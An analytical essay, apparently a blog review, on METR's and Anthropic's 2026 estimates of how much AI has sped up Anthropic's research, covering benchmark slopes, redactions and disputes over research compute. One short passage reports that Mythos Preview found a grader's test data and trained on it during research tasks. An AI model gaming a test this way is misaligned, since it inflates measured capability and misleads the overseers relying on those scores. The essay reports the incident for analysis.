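Larger training runs can have this effect. If a company trains a much bigger model than before, its best score jumps once, and its later models may then improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. A line fitted just after the jump looks the same whether the company has made a one-time gain or started to progress faster, and only scores from later models can distinguish the two. Opus 4.7 could have helped, but Anthropic's method excludes it because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. Fitting a second slope to models of similar size or training cost would make use of such releases.

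In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report's staff survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and a questionable framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

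METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully, which is the situation the pace threshold is supposed to detect. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR then updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

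### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators, signs that appear before finished models, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

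This makes it harder to choose a baseline. If the 2025 pace counts as the fastest extended progress without AI, Anthropic needs to double an already fast rate to reach the threshold. If that pace would have faded without AI, some of what looks like continued human progress is due to AI.

The report also contained evidence that the index and a model's usefulness for research can move in different directions. It included results from CoBench, a set of 449 problems from Anthropic's own research and development. A Chinese news article, 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, gives the scores:

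| Model | Share of CoBench problems solved | Change in AECI from the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | Rise of more than 1.5 points |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | Rise of about 1.5 points, with wide error bars |

Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on AECI but lower on CoBench, which uses problems from Anthropic's own work. Model 2 gained less on AECI than Mythos 5 had, but did much better on CoBench. CoBench is only one test, so some of this could be due to chance or to the particular problems it uses. But if AI speeds up research by solving problems like these, a slope fitted to AECI could miss some of the change. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its technical staff would need to score at least 85% on CoBench.

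A company can also raise its index, even unintentionally, by training its models for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. AECI uses the benchmarks that Anthropic regularly tracks, and teams tend to improve what they track. Models may also cheat. During the research tasks in April, Mythos Preview found the test data that the grader used and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic detected this and excluded the run, but any undetected cheating would make the model seem more capable.

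METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) draws on a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, because figures in the private version implied 1.97x.

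The public wording was accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, since moving the breakpoint by one model in April had more than doubled the ratio. So someone who accepted the 1.97 figure would have little reason to be confident that Anthropic was below the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

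### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model's ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends". A model in line with the trend could still bring the company to the twofold threshold if AI's contribution to research was growing quickly.

The estimates in later cards were higher. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a November post on METR's investigation, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites a speedup of at least 1.5x from the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7x from a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. He argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them brought METR's estimate to nearly 2x. Outsiders who fit a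 line to released models may therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if their calculation is correct.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two configurations of the same model, on November 9. METR had tested the model in September, before completing its larger investigation. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks where success is easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain".

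Mowshowitz (2026) rejected that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card, pointing out that METR had estimated a pace of about 1.9x only days earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had also concluded from METR's report and the text of Anthropic's policy that the threshold had already been crossed.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and described the threshold in its prospectus, the document that informs investors about a company and its risks. Zinner compared three versions:

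| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the November 10 determination on its overall rate of progress across models and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This doesn't strictly contradict the previous day's system card, which was about a single model. But a reader who saw only the card would have got a very different impression of how close Anthropic was to a doubling.

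The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations, which is reasonable because much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", as it wrote in the prospectus. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model every three months, each scoring 5 points higher than the last, and a new method takes four months to reach a released model. On January 1, AI doubles the pace of research. The April model contains only methods from before December, so it gains the usual 5 points. The July model contains methods from December to February, two months of which were at double pace, so it gains about 8. The October model is the first to gain 10. By then the company has been doing research twice as fast for nine months, but a line fitted from April onwards gives a slope ratio of only about 1.8.

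Forecasts can give an earlier warning, but outsiders can't easily check them. In the prospectus, Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them, because Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing models. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for security threats and for concerning behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports subject to outside review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. On November 10, Anthropic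 was still working out the implications of having met the threshold.

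## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the dispute over causes

Five days before Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold, METR published its own estimate of how much the company had sped up. METR also guessed how much of the speedup came from AI, which a line fitted to benchmark scores can't show. Most of the later argument has been about that guess.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

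In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says the internal data included metrics on pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) and on reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks). METR also lists training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

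### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

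Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern. An account of which research steps AI speeds up most, and how, would be useful to any competitor, and faster progress everywhere would leave less time to deal with the risks. However, the redactions also mean that outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

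Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part, and he suggests Congress subpoena Anthropic to see it. The redacted evidence may well be stronger, but it is not decisive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but omitted details included in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

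### How much faster the models improved

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers random variation under one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doubled its pace.

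The estimate also fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated. Suppose the index shows Anthropic gaining 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9. If the company was actually gaining about 20 points a year in the earlier period, the ratio is 1.4, and the larger figure comes mostly from a baseline that is too low.

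The other reading is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If other companies train their models for particular benchmarks, those benchmarks will look easier than they are, and Anthropic's models will get too little credit for doing well on them. If this affects recent models most, 1.9x is closer to the truth. The two readings have opposite implications, and METR's public evidence doesn't show which is right.

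METR judged overall that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa attributes this view to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks automatically by rewarding correct answers, so models may be improving faster on them than on vaguer work. Choosing which research project to pursue is among the least well-specified tasks in research.

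### How METR arrived at 80%

An acceleration in the index could come from AI labor, larger training runs, more staff, more computing power for experiments, or good ideas that people would have had anyway. METR was most confident about training runs. Anthropic was already training with more compute each year before October 2025, so training runs could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's data on training compute in each domain, and it is confident that faster growth does not explain the acceleration.

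Outsiders had considered this explanation plausible because they couldn't see those data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores at Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might have used more compute than its trend predicted. Leaks had described a new tier of models larger than Opus. METR's finding makes extra training compute an unlikely explanation for the whole year, although a larger model may still have contributed to the jump in April.

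Researchers can also get credit for gains that came partly from more training compute, because many methods work best in very large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Crediting the whole 4x to the researchers who found the design would ignore the contribution of growth in compute. Davidson thinks this error is small, because companies probably remeasure their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

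METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Globaia adds in a summary of the report that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, so it does not imply that AI is doing research on its own.

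The cause of progress can change while its pace stays the same. Researchers might find a new training method that raises scores quickly for six months. Once they have used up its benefits, progress should slow unless something else makes up the difference. If AI is helping them find the next improvements sooner, scores keep rising at the new rate, and the chart doesn't show that the cause has changed.

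Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continued pace to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. The 80% is therefore a judgment by experts who saw a great deal of evidence, and outsiders can't reproduce it.

If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace from 1x to 1.9x, it alone would have added 0.72 (80% of 0.9), raising the pace to about 1.7x. Assuming the causes multiply rather than add gives nearly the same answer, since 1.9 to the power of 0.8 is 1.67. The table applies the 80% share to METR's other estimates.

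| Estimate of the acceleration | Pace relative to before October 2025 | Pace with AI's 80% share alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 1.72x |
| Low end of the 95% interval | 1.5x | 1.40x |
| High end of the 95% interval | 2.8x | 2.44x |
| Lowest under other analysis choices | 1.1x | 1.08x |
| Highest under other analysis choices | 2.9x | 2.52x |
| All developers' models included | 1.4x | 1.32x |

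This calculation combines an average of 1.9x over the year from October 2025 with METR's guess of 80% for the end of that year. If AI's share was much lower at the start of the year, its average share was below 80%. With an average share of 50%, AI would have raised the year's pace to only 1.45x.

### Who paid for the experiments

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who studies AI research, accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in *research compute*, which researchers use to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more research compute. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

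He uses Greenblatt's formula from the Redwood Research post, in which research pace is labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies the useful work of Anthropic's researchers by K. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each extra unit of research compute is worth more than before. The value of an extra unit is proportional to

(labor / compute)^0.55

A company that spends well buys compute until an extra unit is worth no more than it costs. If the cost per unit stays the same, the ratio of labor to compute has to return to its old level, so compute also rises by a factor of K. Research pace then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of this increase and compute for 45%.

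Tadepalli applies this division to METR's 80%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written news site's summary of his post, gives the result as 44% for AI labor, 36% for research compute, and 20% for other causes. AI labor would account for about 0.4 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace.

The 44% figure for AI's share depends on the exponents. The share would run from 24% to 56% across Greenblatt's range for the labor exponent, 0.3 to 0.7.

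Some of the staff quotations in METR's report fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Running many more experiments takes more compute, unless the experiments are smaller. But if Anthropic had increased research compute fully in line with AI labor, compute should have been no scarcer relative to labor than before. If researchers now wait for compute rather than code, their company may have increased compute too little for Tadepalli's 45% to apply.

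The assumption that compute has a constant cost is the weakest part of the argument, and Tadepalli says it is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips, which are in short supply, or take them away from training and from paying customers. If the cost of an extra unit rises by a factor m each time research compute doubles, the same reasoning implies that compute rises by K^x, where

x = 0.55 / (0.55 + log₂ m)

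The table shows the result if AI triples the useful work of researchers and other causes account for 20% of the acceleration.

| Rise in the cost of an extra unit with each doubling of research compute | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the gain from AI and compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0x | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.2x | 63% | 50% |
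| 50% | 1.7x | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 1.4x | 81% | 64% |

The last row matches a figure in Barlark's summary, where AI's share of the combined gain from AI and compute reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The table also shows that Tadepalli's headline result is sensitive to this assumption. If each doubling makes extra compute even 15% more expensive, AI's share of the whole acceleration returns to half. He replies that labor and compute may be complements, in which case compute responds more strongly than in the table. Barlark reports that AI's share then stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

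Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was too slow to move compute into research. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. He would be "shocked" if leading companies didn't reconsider every month how they divide compute. That is a guess, but a sensible one. Contracts for chips and data centers can take much longer than a month to arrange, but moving existing chips between teams can be faster.

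One could also defend METR's figure by arguing that labor matters much more than the formula assumes, with a split of roughly 90 to 10. Tadepalli finds this implausible because Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which points to a labor exponent below 0.55 and an even smaller share for AI.

He makes a good case that METR's 80% includes some effect of research compute. His case that AI's share is below half is weaker, because it depends on compute having been easy to get in a year when AI companies were short of it.

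### Whether that compute counts as an effect of AI

Tadepalli's charitable explanation of METR's number is that METR may have credited AI with the benefit of extra research compute because that compute was useful only once AI had made researchers faster. If so, he and METR could agree about everything that happened at Anthropic and still report different shares.

This choice can make a large difference. For example, if AI triples the useful work of a company's researchers and the company responds by tripling its research compute, its research pace triples. The pace would have risen to 3^0.55 = 1.83x with AI alone and 3^0.45 = 1.64x with the added compute alone.

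Adopting AI alone would therefore have produced 0.83 of the total gain of 2, or 42%. If the company lost its AI now but kept the compute, its pace would fall from 3x to 1.64x, a loss of 68% of the gain. If AI had never arrived, the company wouldn't have bought the extra compute and would have none of the gain, so by that comparison AI is responsible for 100% of it. Tadepalli's 55% lies between 42% and 68% because using logarithms divides the joint effect of AI and compute between them.

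None of these figures is wrong. The 100% figure is a natural answer for someone who wants to know what AI has changed in the world, just as a historian might count the extra cotton fields among the effects of the spinning machine. It also suits a company asking whether it has entered a feedback loop, since better AI leads to faster research in this example, partly through the compute budget.

The separate contributions of compute and AI labor matter more to a government deciding how to slow AI research. If research compute had stayed at its old level, the pace in the example would be 1.83x instead of 3x. Tadepalli concludes that his account supports rules that restrict research compute. Such rules would do less if almost all of the acceleration came from AI labor without extra compute.

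The choice matters somewhat less for Anthropic's threshold, because the policy requires AI to account for only a substantial part of the doubling. Even if extra research compute counts as a separate cause, 44% is arguably substantial.

Research compute could also have grown for reasons unrelated to AI making researchers faster. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and more revenue means more money for compute. A company that buys chips because its products sell well would have bought them even if AI had done nothing for its researchers. The effect of those chips shouldn't count as AI uplift by any of the comparisons above, except to the extent that Anthropic was already adding research compute at the same rate before October 2025, in which case they are part of the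 baseline.

### How Cotra and the AI Futures Project read the report

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She concludes that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, and argues that a doubled overall pace implies a far larger speedup of researchers.

She works backwards from a doubling of the overall pace. If training compute grows no faster than before, that doubling requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2–3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share are both uncertain. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so that research pace rises with the square root of labor. Labor therefore has to rise about 4–9x, the square of 2–3x.

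Cotra adds a correction for ideas getting harder to find. When research speeds up, people use up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to add more and more labor just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x after several months, although she thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

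Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12x from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. This agreement is weak evidence because earlier staff estimates were probably too high, and these may be as well.

Her 10x is far above Kwa's 3.5x for a doubling, mostly because his figure covers only research pace and doesn't correct for ideas getting harder to find.

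Tadepalli's argument would lower her estimate considerably. With a labor exponent of 0.55 and no extra research compute, speeding up methods by 2.5 to 3 times requires a researcher uplift of 5.3x to 7.4x. If research compute grew in proportion to the uplift, an uplift of 2.5x to 3x, less than half as large, would produce the same speedup. These figures don't correct for ideas getting harder to find.

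Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound, as better models speed up researchers more and those researchers produce better models sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, and one year of data can't show that it will. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

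The AI Futures Project also changed its forecasts a lot. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Uplift was already an important input to their forecasts, so a higher estimate of it moves the dates a lot.

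These forecasts depend on the attribution as well as the slope. The feedback from better models to faster research is strong if AI accounts for 80% of an extra 0.9, but weaker or at least slower if AI accounts for 44% and the rest needs ever more chips. Still, Tadepalli doesn't conclude that a runaway acceleration is unlikely. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of his simulations with a fixed amount of compute and human labor.

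Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly, because he thought the acceleration had been visible for months. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its assessment toward finding a speedup.

### Reasons for doubt

The best reason to doubt the 80% is that a similar acceleration has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This was before Claude Code existed, and it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a new emphasis on reinforcement learning. If a change in training methods could almost double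 the pace in 2024, another could have done so in late 2025, when METR itself thinks other causes were important.

METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it consists almost entirely of the faster pace that followed. That makes a further 1.9x increase harder to dismiss as a return to normal. METR also had interviews and internal data on what produced the gains, while Epoch AI's index shows only that they happened. Still, given the precedent, we can infer very little about the cause from the slope alone, and the more informative evidence is mostly redacted.

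O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, accepts that AI tools are delivering practical gains but doubts that the acceleration will continue. He argues that faster labor shifts the bottleneck to hardware and to checking results. This is a good objection to extrapolating from a single year, but a weaker one to METR's estimate for that year, because the measured pace already includes any time experiments spent waiting.

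O'Shei's concern also seems to conflict with METR's finding that experiment compute would not be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks METR is right because Anthropic can buy more compute. If so, O'Shei's limit depends on how long Anthropic can keep buying more.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for the benchmarks in its internal index. METR suggests the opposite, that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The 1.4x estimate would be closer to the truth if Anthropic has trained more heavily for its own benchmarks since October 2025, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

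Other estimates of AI's effect earlier in 2026 were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup at 1.6x for engineering but only 1.15x to 1.2x for overall progress. If METR's AI-only figure of 1.7x is right, either AI's contribution has grown a great deal since then or the earlier estimates were too low. A reader who trusts those estimates should probably settle on a figure somewhat below METR's.

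Anthropic has given outsiders little reason to think that METR was badly wrong about the pace. Brinsa notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The company's November 10 determination also suggests that METR wasn't far off, but it doesn't confirm METR's 80% figure because Anthropic based it partly on expected future progress.

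### Data that would separate the accounts

A monthly record of research compute starting well before October 2025 would best test Tadepalli's argument. If research compute grew no faster in 2026 than in 2024, he is wrong, and AI's share could be close to 80%. If it grew two or three times as much as the old trend predicts, he is probably right about a large part of the acceleration. METR's published statement about training compute would be true in either case.

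*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to collect such records. Each company would log how many hours its chips spent on each job, and whether the job was research, serving customers, internal use of AI or monitoring. The logs are meant to verify an agreed slowdown. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. The logs would also show how quickly research compute grew. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic version would not be robust against cheating, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

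Anthropic has proposed something similar in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It describes measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute, and it includes a snapshot of all three. Tadepalli's claim is about a change over time, so a single snapshot of compute can't test it, but regular publication eventually could. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

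Researchers also need to know why Anthropic bought the compute. Planning documents might show whether managers increased research budgets because their teams had more ideas to test or because revenue had grown. The documents might also show what the company gave up to get the extra chips, which would help researchers estimate how steeply the cost rises.

Measuring improvements in methods separately would also help. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data on how they measure algorithmic progress. If Anthropic published how much compute it needed to reach a fixed score at several sizes of training run, outsiders could check whether methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Tadepalli's simulations also show the need for such data, since the pace of efficiency improvements accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration.

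Comparing companies could help show whether AI labor or a new training method caused the acceleration. Training methods tend to spread, so a new one should eventually help every developer that adopts it. AI labor should help most where the internal models are strongest and staff use them most. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets much less speedup than its rivals, because its models are worse at coding and research and its staff probably use them less. If Google's models still accelerated as much as Anthropic's, AI labor would be a less likely explanation, unless Google's researchers are using Anthropic's models, which the post suggests is possible.
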